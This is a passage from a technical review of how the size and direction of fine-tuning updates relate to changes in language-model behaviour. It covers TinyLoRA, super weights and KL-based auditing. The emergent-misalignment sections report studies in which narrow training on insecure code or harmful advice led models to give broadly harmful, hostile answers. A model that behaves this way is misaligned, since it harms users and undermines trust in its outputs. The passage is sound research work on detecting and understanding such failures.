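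An 8% weight change may therefore have a larger effect in a wide model than in a narrow one. But the 1/√n rule can't be used to convert figures between real models, because it ignores constant factors and describes networks trained from random weights, whereas a long fine-tune accumulates changes in many directions.

### Lazy training

In an extreme case, an arbitrarily small weight change can change the output by a fixed amount. For example, suppose a model with one weight $w$ and output $\alpha(w^2 - 1)$ starts at $w = 1$, where its output is 0, and has to learn to output 1. The weight has to grow by 41%, to √2, if $\alpha$ is 1, but by only 0.5%, to 1.005, if $\alpha$ is 100.

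Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, proved a general version of this. If a smooth model starts with zero output and the output is multiplied by $\alpha$, then over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount proportional to at most $1/\alpha$. For large $\alpha$, the model behaves throughout training almost like its linear approximation around the starting weights $w_0$:

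$$f(w, x) \approx f(w_0, x) + \nabla_w f(w_0, x)\cdot(w - w_0)$$

In the one-weight example, this approximation gives a final output of 0.83 for $\alpha = 1$ and 0.998 for $\alpha = 100$, where the true output is 1 in both cases. Chizat and colleagues call this regime lazy training. When the loss is squared error, a model is in it if

$$\kappa = \lVert f(w_0) - y^{*}\rVert\, \frac{\lVert D^2 f(w_0)\rVert}{\lVert D f(w_0)\rVert^2} \ll 1$$

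where $y^{*}$ is the target, $Df$ is the slope of the output with respect to the weights, and $D^2f$ is how fast that slope changes. The condition holds when the model can reach the target before its slope has changed much. In the example, $\kappa$ is $1/(2\alpha)$, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

Width can have the same effect as a large $\alpha$, because a wide network sums the contributions of many units, and tiny changes in each can add up to a large change in the output. With the usual random starting weights, networks become lazy as all their layers get wider without limit. But the networks that work well in practice don't seem to be lazy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Chizat and colleagues trained two wide image networks in the lazy regime and got accuracies of 56.7% and 61.7%. Trained normally, the same kinds of network reached 91.0% and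 89.7%.

Fine-tuning might be closer to lazy training, since it starts from a network that already works. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* makes this comparison because the weights move so little (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025; a different Chen from the one behind *Who Built This Model?*). But for training to be lazy, the model must also stay close to its linear approximation.

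### Two equal steps with unequal effects

How much a step changes a model's predictions depends on its direction as well as its length. Put all the weight changes into one long list, $\delta$. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions is zero when $\delta$ is zero and can never be negative, so it has no first-order term. For small steps, what remains is

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}F\delta, \qquad \delta^{\top}F\delta = \mathbb{E}\big[(\delta\cdot\nabla \log p(y \mid x))^2\big]$$

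$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to weight changes in each direction. The average is over inputs $x$ and the model's own outputs $y$. Zhu and colleagues derive the limit on the size of an RL step in their three-gate explanation from this relation.

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the gap between their scores is $z = 10a + 0.1b$. Both weights, $a$ and $b$, start at zero, so each token has a probability of 50%. The Fisher matrix is

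$$F = 0.25\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 1 \\ 1 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

Moving $a$ by 0.1 raises the first token's probability to 73%. The formula gives a KL divergence of 0.125, close to the exact value of 0.120. Moving $b$ by 0.1 raises the probability only to 50.25%, with a KL divergence of 0.0000125. The steps are equally long, but the first changes the predictions 10,000 times as much by this measure.

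For a different input, the gap might be $z = 0.1a + 10b$, which would swap the effects of the two steps. The Fisher matrix therefore depends on which inputs go into the average. If the average covers only ordinary text, $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ can be close to zero for a step that has a large effect on a rare prompt. By contrast, moving along one of the continuous symmetries described earlier doesn't change the output for any input, so $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ is exactly zero.

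Chen and colleagues compared weight changes of equal size in three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. One change was in a random direction, and the other was in the most damaging direction they could find with gradient descent. In Qwen2.5-7B, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0015 per weight left the scores for maths and general knowledge unchanged at 84% and 76%. This noise changes the weights by very roughly 5% to 10%, if they are about as large as those Miahi and Belilovsky measured in other models. In the worst direction, every score collapsed at the smallest change they tried. In practice, brief fine-tuning on harmful examples can move a model in a direction that is almost as damaging.

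The Fisher formula suggests why the gap is so wide. A random step is spread over billions of directions, so its effect depends on their average sensitivity, and a few very sensitive directions barely raise that average. The worst step goes entirely in the most sensitive direction.

It is possible to guarantee something from length alone, but not much. Chen and colleagues apply a theorem about models that have random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to their weights. For a test scored from 0 to 1, fine-tuning can't change the average score of such a noisy model by more than

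$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

With $\sigma = 0.003$, the value they use for Qwen2.5-7B on a safety test, this limit reaches 1 at a length of 0.0075 and rules nothing out beyond that. Even the small DPO update in Altaf's experiments, on a model less than a tenth as large, had a length of 1.37. The guarantee is far too weak for ordinary fine-tunes because it has to cover the worst direction.

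### Many layers and near-ties

Small changes in separate layers can add up to a large one. Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, start with a network that just multiplies its input by two numbers, $f(x) = abx$. If both numbers change, the relative change in the output is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{|\Delta a|}{|a|}\right)\left(1 + \frac{|\Delta b|}{|b|}\right) - 1$$

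For $L$ layers with relative changes $r_1, \dots, r_L$, they use the same pattern as a model:

$$\prod_{l=1}^{L}(1 + r_l) - 1$$

If every layer's multiplier rises by 5%, the output grows by 10% over two layers and 118% over 16. If each of the 16 multipliers instead randomly went up or down by 5%, the output would typically change by about 20%.

To test the idea, the researchers trained networks with 2 and 16 layers to recognise handwritten digits, then moved all the weights along the gradient by various relative amounts. The loss grew almost exponentially with the size of the change in the 16-layer network, but much more slowly in the 2-layer one.

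The product is only a rough guide for a transformer, because each layer's result is added to a running vector and the changes don't simply multiply. It also uses the Frobenius norm, which is reasonable only if weights and updates are spread over directions in a similar way. Yang and colleagues later identified that assumption as a mistake, since updates are usually concentrated in far fewer directions than weights.

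A tiny change in a network's output scores can change which token comes next. Suppose a model solving a word problem gives "add" a probability of 50.1% and "multiply" 49.9%, and always picks the more likely word. If an update swaps the two probabilities, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions at that token is only about 0.000008. But the model now writes "multiply", and the rest of the answer builds on that word. If each token had an independent 1% chance of changing like this, about 95% of 300-token answers would change.

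This matters most when the model always picks the most likely token. If it samples at random, the update hardly changes how often each token appears. Picking the most likely token can also hide a large change, since a token whose probability falls from 99% to 60% is still picked. This partly explains why Chen and colleagues saw flat scores under random noise. When they measured likelihoods instead of right and wrong answers, the curve was smooth, without a flat region. The noisy models also often phrased their solutions differently but reached the same correct answer.

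### Random updates as large as a real one

To test whether the size of an update predicts its effect, Altaf compared updates of the same size on Qwen3-0.6B, where post-training changed the weights by 12.7%. For every attention and MLP matrix, he drew a random update with the same Frobenius norm as the real one and added it to the model. In another version, he kept the real update's singular values and randomised only the directions. He then tested each model on the 1,319 problems in GSM8K.

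| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% |
| Base + random update (two draws) | 4.1% and 4.8% |
| Base + random directions with the real singular values | 5.8% |
| Instruct model (base + real update) | 64.5% |
| Instruct model + random update | 11.9% |

The random updates badly damaged the base model, while the real update turned it into a working assistant. Part of the drop in accuracy came from rambling, since 29% to 59% of the damaged models' answers reached the length limit, compared with 5% for the original base model. But even among the answers that finished, only 7% to 8% were correct, compared with 63% for the original.

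The real update did much worse with the base model's style of prompt. When Altaf added the update to the base model's attention and MLP matrices, kept the base model's embeddings, and used that style of prompt, accuracy was only 19.9%. The model hit the length limit before finishing 59% of its answers. Of the answers it finished, 42% were correct, still far more than with a random update.

On Wikipedia text, the real update did more harm than the random ones, raising the base model's perplexity to 50.1 compared with 33.1. Because the real update did less harm to maths, which kind of update changed the model more depends on the task.

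The experiment covers only one small model and one maths test, and larger models probably tolerate random changes better. Chen and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5 family tolerated a wider range of noise. The version with half a billion weights had almost no tolerable range, and the 32-billion version had nearly twice the range of the 7-billion version.

Random changes can also improve a model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models, with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight. A larger share of the changes improved performance on a given task in larger models, though a change that helped with one task often hurt others. Chen and colleagues, however, found that noise of the same strength cut the 7-billion-parameter model's coding score from 88% to 45%. The difference may be partly because the two studies used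 different tests, and Gan and Isola counted the successes among many random changes.

Gan and Isola then picked the best of these altered models and combined their answers by voting, which worked about as well as standard RL methods. They took this as a sign that large models have many specialist models near them in weight space. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, but matched or beat them on most reasoning tasks by adding a random bias to the output scores instead of changing the weights. The benefit may therefore come mostly from choosing among varied answers. Even so, random weight changes of the same size don't all have the same effect.

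Altaf's version with the real singular values matches the real update in size, stable rank, effective rank and every other measure of the spectrum. Only the directions differ, yet accuracy is 5.8% instead of 64.5%. An update's effect therefore depends on how its directions line up with the vectors that reach each matrix and with what later layers do with the result, and can't be determined from size and spectrum alone. The experiment doesn't show whether the real update mostly leaves the computations needed for maths unchanged, or changes them in several layers at once so that they still work together.

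## Experiments in which small updates changed behaviour greatly

Training 13 numbers substantially raised one language model's maths scores, and training a single rank-1 adapter made another model give harmful answers to ordinary questions. These updates were small in how many numbers or directions the training could use, but not necessarily small relative to the original weights, because training can change the weights a lot along a single direction.

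### Thirteen trained numbers

Even at rank 1, an ordinary LoRA trains two vectors for each matrix, which comes to about three million numbers for Llama 3 8B. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, a version that can shrink to a single trained number. It builds the update from the original matrix's own leading directions:

$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

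$U$ and $V$ hold the $r$ strongest output and input directions of the original matrix, and $\Sigma$ holds their singular values. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random $r$ by $r$ matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers $v_1$ to $v_u$. In the main experiments, $r$ was 2.

For example, suppose the two largest singular values are 4 and 3, the only random matrix happens to swap the two directions, and training sets $v_1$ to 0.1. The middle of the formula is then

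$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \times 0.1 \times \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

An input along the strongest input direction previously produced an output only along the strongest output direction, but now it also produces a small output along the second-strongest.

Several matrices can share the same trained number. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 attention and MLP matrices, so if each matrix uses one number and only 13 numbers are trained, about 15 matrices share each number.

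Like an ordinary LoRA, the update changes practically every entry of each matrix, so the 13 trained numbers alter billions of weights, except where rounding erases the change. The update fits into 26 bytes only because anyone with the original model and the random matrices can compute the weight changes from those numbers.

Some of the earlier measures, such as subspace overlap, would miss this kind of update. The update only mixes the two leading directions with each other, so the subspace they span stays the same. The overlap of the 32 strongest directions would be exactly 1 as long as the two altered directions stayed among them. The stable rank of each matrix's update is at most 2, which correctly indicates a concentrated change.

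Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, with a reward for correct answers. They tried seven learning rates for each number of trained parameters and reported the best, averaged over three seeds.

| Trained numbers | Accuracy after RL | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Even a single trained number raised accuracy by about four points with RL. SFT worked best with at least a million.

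Their explanation is that the model has to absorb more information in SFT than in RL. An example answer contains many tokens, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of them, including wording that is irrelevant to getting the sum right. In RL, the only useful information in an attempt is whether it was correct, which is at most one bit. With four attempts per problem and three passes through the data, the whole run provides at most 90,000 bits. A very small update may have room for that signal but not for the wording of thousands of solutions. This is still a hypothesis, because the SFT runs also trained on text the model hadn't written itself, which could account for some of the gap.

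The three-gate explanation holds that RL mostly avoids a matrix's leading directions. TinyLoRA can change only those directions, and RL still worked with it, so RL doesn't need to avoid them.

### New skill or existing skill?

Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold a method for solving word problems, so most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and training changed only the style of its answers, perhaps by making them longer. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best scores, as one would expect if training mainly draws out what a model already has.

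Much of the 15-point gain could have come from learning to present answers in the form the test expected. A second set of experiments, on harder problems, lists the same model's GSM8K score before fine-tuning as 88.2% instead of 76%. The higher figure comes from an earlier study with its own evaluation setup. Measured from that baseline, training 13 numbers adds less than four points.

That explanation works less well for harder tests. The table shows percentage accuracy after RL on competition-style problems. The last column averages six maths tests, including the three shown.

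| Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the average improvement from full training, and training 196 gave 87% of it. The first and last rows come from the earlier study, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but an average gain of ten points is hard to explain by formatting alone.

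The results may also depend on the choice of model. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case a tiny update would only have to bring out solutions the model had already partly learned. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, and Morris and colleagues estimate that Qwen needs about a tenth as many as Llama to reach the same performance. Earlier training on similar problems would explain this gap, but so might other differences in how the two model families were built.

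Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested TinyLoRA on tasks beyond maths. They trained an ordinary LoRA on Qwen3.5-4B with RL, then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate it, using the ordinary LoRA version to score every token of the TinyLoRA version's answers. Across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the TinyLoRA version kept 84% to 97% of the ordinary LoRA version's accuracy. On maths, this method gave about 10% more reward than training TinyLoRA directly with RL, so part of the difficulty with tiny updates is finding the right one.

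They also proved a guarantee about accuracy on new problems. An update with a very short description can't memorise the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems, so the updated model's accuracy on them must largely carry over to other problems of the same kind. The guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's, and they took this as evidence of new capabilities. But the proof assumes that the base model is independent of the problems, so it can't rule out that pretraining had included some of them.

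Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the skill is new. Giving the untrained model many attempts at each problem would help, since a skill it already has should show up in some of them. On present evidence, the training seems more likely to have drawn out an existing skill than to have taught a new one. This distinction makes no practical difference to someone comparing weights, because in either case an update with only two directions in each matrix can greatly change a model's maths scores.

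### Super weights

An even smaller edit can severely damage a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set a single weight of Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

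Zeroing the weight is a very small relative change. The weight is in a down-projection matrix of 4,096 by 11,008. If the matrix's typical entry were 0.02, its norm would be about 134, so zeroing a weight of size 1 would change the matrix by about 0.7% and the whole model by less than 0.1%.

Yu and colleagues traced the damage through the network. In one early layer, a hidden unit of the MLP becomes unusually active, and the super weight amplifies that activity into an enormous value in one coordinate of the vector passed from layer to layer. Later layers carry that value along almost unchanged, whatever the prompt. Without the super weight, the model puts far too much probability on common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. Restoring the enormous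 value by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. In five, they removed weights at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and perplexity rose by a factor of several hundred or more in each model. In the other five, they removed the two largest weights instead, which had no effect. They concluded that the phenomenon isn't universal. But Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for spikes in activity, not by size, so those five models may have super weights that aren't among their two largest weights. The safer conclusion is that a weight's size doesn't reveal its importance.

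In another experiment, researchers trained only selected weights of OLMo-1B on four-choice science questions. Before this training, the model scored 60.7%. Training only the 4,096 largest weights reduced the score to 26.3%, about the level of guessing, while training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down matrices raised it to 64.2%. Updates to equally few weights therefore had opposite effects depending on which weights were trained, although the random selection was run only once.

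Some models split each MLP into many "experts" and use a few at a time. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a related pattern in these models, in which a very small number of experts play a pivotal role.

Zeroing a super weight shows how much a tiny change can do, but it is deliberate damage and doesn't show what fine-tuning usually does. Ordinary training seems to leave these weights in place, since Yu and colleagues found them at the same positions in instruction-tuned models as in their base models.

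### Emergent misalignment

Behaviour can also go wrong without obvious damage to the model's abilities. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws in any example. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code.

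Researchers usually test for misalignment by asking a model eight open-ended questions many times. A second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, which roughly means how safe and well intentioned the answer is. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least about 50 for coherence.

These rates should be read with some caution. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of those, but to only 6% of 48 questions chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the same answers produce substantially different rates depending on the judge and the thresholds. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable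 than comparisons between studies.

The same paper distinguishes emergent misalignment from the more familiar problem that even light fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that a rank-1 adapter, like the one-direction update in the earlier calculation, is enough to cause emergent misalignment. They trained on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports instead of code.

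*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. The model became misaligned both with a single rank-1 adapter and with rank-32 adapters throughout the network. Training on safe advice then reversed the change within about 40 examples, and further training on risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again, so the apparent resistance had come from the difference in length.

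Rao and colleagues also checked a possible warning sign in the weights, an abrupt turn in the adapter's direction during training. Turner and colleagues had seen such a turn at about the time the misbehaviour appeared. Rao and colleagues saw one in the first round of training but not in later rounds, and across their experiments such turns didn't consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

A rank-1 adapter can have less effect than a larger one. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tested how strongly Qwen2.5-14B favoured harmless tasks when fitted with rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. The rank-1 adapters trained on sports and financial advice removed about half of that preference, and the rank-32 adapters removed far more.

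### The rank ladder

With insecure code, the relation between rank and misbehaviour can be reversed. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples at four LoRA ranks, using the same examples, prompt format and starting weights each time. They collected 800 answers to the eight questions from each model.

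| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Coherent answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% | 5.4% |

Full supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave about 0.3%, averaged over several seeds. The model misbehaved more when the method restricted the update more tightly.

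Models trained at higher ranks answered more of the questions with code, which left less prose that could count as misaligned. The share of prose fell from about 80% to 12%, but the misaligned share of coherent prose also fell, from 15.8% to 3.1%. In a related model trained with full SFT, a prompt that asked for reasoning first raised the share of prose from 26% to about 90%, and at most 1.8% of the coherent prose was misaligned. Varying the learning rate and the length of training didn't produce the misalignment effect under full SFT either.

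The rank-1 model misbehaved about 30 times as often as the full SFT model, even though full SFT moved the vectors inside the network 1.75 times as far from their original values. A larger overall change therefore doesn't explain the pattern.

The comparison across ranks uses only one run per rank. At rank 32 that run gave 5.1%, while the average over several seeds was 3.4%, so neighbouring ranks could easily swap order in a repeat. The difference between LoRA at rank 32 and full SFT is more reliable because it held across four seeds. The rank-1 model was the least coherent of the four models, so some general damage may have contributed to its misaligned answers.

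The stepwise pattern across ranks does not appear in smaller models. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights, fine-tuned on insecure code, gave misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at every rank.

Whether full SFT makes a model misaligned depends partly on the data. Full SFT on bad medical advice made the 32-billion-weight model misaligned in about 22% of answers, compared with about 1% after good medical advice. The 7-billion-weight version reached about 24%. Full SFT is therefore not safe in general, and even a small model can become broadly misaligned with some training data.

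More openly harmful data didn't always have a stronger effect. Drake and Eberstadt had the training answers rated for how explicit the harm was, then compared the ratings with the misalignment that full SFT produced:

| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
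| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

### Penalising the size of the update

Perhaps low-rank training causes misalignment only because it keeps the update small. To test this, Drake and Eberstadt repeated full SFT on insecure code with a penalty on the update's squared length, added to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of current weights, $\theta_0$ is the list of starting weights, and a larger $\lambda$ forces a smaller update. If the small size of the update caused the misbehaviour seen with LoRA, a strong enough penalty should have produced the same misbehaviour.

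| $\lambda$ | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | | |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | | |
| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0% | 99% |

The penalty clearly had an effect, since the strongest setting eliminated the insecure code. But misalignment stayed near zero. It rose from 0.12% to 1.12%, or from one answer in 800 to nine, which probably isn't meaningful. Training on good medical advice gives about the same rate. Also, only coherent answers can count as misaligned, and the most heavily penalised model gave more of them.

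So shrinking the update is not enough to cause emergent misalignment. The penalty limits the update's total size but, unlike a low rank, not the number of directions it can use. The test can't show whether a small update would preserve existing misalignment, because full SFT without the penalty produced almost none. The test also used only one run per setting.

### Reusing an existing direction

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that a tightly restricted update has to use something the model already has. Earlier studies had found a direction in the running vector that separates misaligned answers from ordinary ones, and adding that direction to the vector makes a model misbehave. Strengthening it also makes insecure code a little more likely. If training can change only a few directions, strengthening this one may be the easiest way to fit the examples, but it also causes broad misbehaviour.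 When training can change more directions, it can build a narrow solution that produces insecure code with little other misbehaviour.

Several of their results support this account:

- **Training loss.** Before fine-tuning, pushing the model towards the misalignment direction made it fit the insecure-code examples better, while a random direction made almost no difference. After full SFT, the direction hardly mattered any more.
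- **Checkpoints.** Full SFT never went through a misaligned phase. Even at step 11, when most answers were still prose, only 6 of 800 were misaligned.
- **Blocking the direction.** When the researchers removed the direction throughout rank-32 training, 2.0% of the resulting model's coherent prose was misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction.

Much of the training-loss benefit may have come from something other than the examples' harmfulness, because the same push also helped the model fit secure code, about 70% as much.

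Training on bad medical advice needs a different explanation, since it causes misalignment even when the training is unrestricted. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that harmful advice is already close to general misbehaviour, so a model that learns one also learns much of the other. The update was spread over many directions. When they rebuilt it from its strongest directions, misalignment rose steadily as they included more.

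With this data, blocking the direction can increase misalignment. When the researchers steered a 7-billion-weight model away from it during training on bad medical advice, average misalignment rose from 24% to 50%. The increase appeared with all three seeds, while steering away from random directions caused none. They think training overcompensated for the steering.

The context of training examples can matter as much as the examples themselves. When the researchers presented the insecure code as part of a legitimate security exercise, misalignment after rank-32 training fell from 4.75% to zero, and the model still wrote code.

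The account has limits. Most of the experiments used one family of models, and many used a single seed. Google's Gemma-2-27B learned to write insecure code but showed only a borderline increase in misalignment, from 0.5% to 1.7%. Full fine-tuning on insecure code reportedly does misalign GPT-4o. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code may be closer to general misbehaviour in that model, but they can't measure this, and an explanation that allows the distance to vary between models is hard to refute. Even in Qwen, where they measured the distance directly, it only weakly separated code from medical advice.

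### How often it happens

Studies that train models on harmful text find emergent misalignment fairly reliably. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, produced it with LoRA in Llama, Qwen and OLMo models of 7 to 14 billion weights. The misalignment spread most readily to requests of the same type as the training data, such as advice or tutoring, and the topic mattered less. Safe examples of almost any type reversed it. These results fit the idea that harmful advice misaligns a model under any training method, even at sizes where Drake and Eberstadt found that insecure code had little effect.

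Insecure code produces misalignment much less reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein trained rank-32 LoRAs on it in 12 open models and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with one seed. This makes the 32-billion-weight Qwen result look less typical, although the studies aren't directly comparable. Instead of the eight questions, Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 unfinished sentences and sampled three completions of each, and a sample of that size could easily miss a rate of 3%.

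They also tested checkpoints during training and found that misalignment tended to appear late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code skill by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment. It became clearly misaligned over the remaining steps, when it had little left to learn. Someone who tracked only performance on the trained task would have missed the change.

In these experiments, stopping training early avoided significant misalignment in every affected run, usually with little loss of the trained skill. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. A lower learning rate normally makes the update smaller, so update size may well matter when the model, data and method stay the same. It is a poor guide to misalignment when they differ, as they do between the rank-1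 and full-SFT runs on Qwen2.5-32B.

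## Testing what the update does: output divergence and its strongest directions

Weight measurements don't show how an update changes a model's behaviour, so two checks should follow any verdict based on them. One compares the two models' outputs on the same text. The other uses the update's strongest directions to look for behaviour that ordinary text wouldn't bring out.

### Estimating KL from sampled text

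The KL divergence between two language models is an average over every answer they could give, and there are far too many to list. Sampling gives an estimate:

1. Collect a set of prompts.
2. Have the old model answer each one, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities.
3. Run both models over the same prompts and answers, and record the probability that each gives to every possible next token.
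4. Compute the KL divergence at each position, add up the values along each answer, and average the totals.

With $\pi_0$ for the old model, $\pi$ for the new one, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for an answer, this estimates

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_0}\Big[\sum_t \sum_v \pi_0(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \log \frac{\pi_0(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\Big]$$

where $t$ runs over the positions in the answer and $v$ over the vocabulary. Suppose that at one position the old model gives three tokens probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the new model gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. That position contributes 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) + 0 = 0.097.

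A version that needs less computation uses only the token the old model wrote and takes the difference between the two models' log probabilities for it. This estimate is correct on average but much noisier, and it can be negative for a single answer.

Total KL divergence grows with the length of the answer. A KL of 0.05 per token adds up to 15 over a 300-token answer, so it helps to report both figures. The two models also need the same vocabulary and prompt format, or part of the measured divergence will come from the format.

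The KL also depends on the order of the two models. Suppose the old model refuses a request 99.9% of the time and the new one refuses only half the time. If refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, the KL is 0.69 with the old model first (forward KL) and 2.76 with the new model first (reverse KL). Forward KL is more sensitive to things the new model has stopped doing, and reverse KL to things it has started doing. An auditor who suspects a new behaviour should also estimate reverse KL, using answers that the new model wrote.

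### KL as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well KL predicts forgetting. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with SFT and RL at different settings, with no KL penalty in the RL runs. For the language models, they measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT reached similar scores only by losing older abilities, most of all in maths.

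Comparing many possible predictors takes far more runs than is practical with language models, so the researchers built a small test called ParityMNIST. A network is given an image of a handwritten digit and must output any even digit if the image shows an even one, or any odd digit if it shows an odd one. Many answers are equally correct, as in most language tasks. The researchers pretrained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. Including checkpoints from partway through training, they had about 500 results per training method.

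For each predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for. All the values come from ParityMNIST.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Fisher-weighted weight change | 0.58 |
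| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| L2 distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| L2 change in activations | 0.55 |
| L1 change in activations | 0.52 |
| L1 weight change (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Sparsity or rank of the weight change | Not applicable |

The researchers measured KL on the digits, and it predicted forgetting on the clothes. This is useful because nobody can list everything a large model could do before fine-tuning. The Fisher-weighted measure predicted forgetting much less well, even though its Fisher matrix came from the clothing task. One likely reason is that the Fisher approximation holds only for small changes to the weights.

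Among the weight measures, the spectral norm did better than the L1 change, as we might expect if movement concentrated in one strong direction matters more than the same movement spread across many. The table doesn't include relative change, stable rank or subspace overlap. The researchers also checked plain rank, but it couldn't predict anything because every update had full rank.

Another experiment suggests that the training method alone doesn't explain the link between KL and forgetting. For each digit image, the researchers worked out the correct answers that would move the network least from its original probabilities, and used them as SFT labels. SFT with these labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off.

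In the language models, the quadratic fit for forward KL had an R² of 0.71. The researchers attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They don't report R² for the weight measures in these models, so the gap between 0.96 and 0.34 may not hold for language models.

### Where the relationship weakens

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026; not the Chen of the random-noise experiments) found a looser relationship. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and estimated forward KL from 100 examples of the new task. "Self-SFT" trains on the original model's own correct answers, while ordinary SFT trains on correct answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama. Each cell gives the KL, then the average drop on other tasks in percentage points.

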